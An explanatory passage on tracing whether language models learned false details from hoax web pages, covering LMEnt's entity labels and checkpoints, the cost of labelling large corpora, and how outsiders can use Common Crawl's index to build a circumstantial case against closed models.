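The labels also identify particular training steps, so a researcher can test copies of an LMEnt model saved before and after it was trained on a passage. The team saved a copy every 1,000 steps, or about every 33 million tokens. If the model's answer changes between two consecutive copies, the cause is probably somewhere in the text between them, but the passage is only a tiny part of that text. Stronger evidence would require retraining the model without the passage.

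LMEnt is much less useful for fabricated pages about private people, because its identification numbers come from Wikidata, a public database in which most private people have no entry. LMEnt also covers only 3.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which took eight powerful processors five days to label. At the same speed, labelling a corpus of 6 trillion tokens would take those eight processors about 23 years, and a thousand of them would need a little over two months. That would be affordable for a large developer but not for most outside researchers.

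Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data. The best substitute is Common Crawl's public index, which lists the pages captured in each crawl. If a false page is in the index, the developer could have trained on it, though a filter may have removed it first. The developer's own crawler may also have collected false pages that the index doesn't list.

An outsider can therefore build only a circumstantial case. It would be fairly strong if a closed model repeatedly gave the same odd detail with web search turned off, the detail appeared on a hoax page, and Common Crawl had captured that page before the model's training cutoff. Even then, the model might have learned the detail from a site that copied the hoax or an article that debunked it. Only the company that trained the model could search its training data for all three sources.
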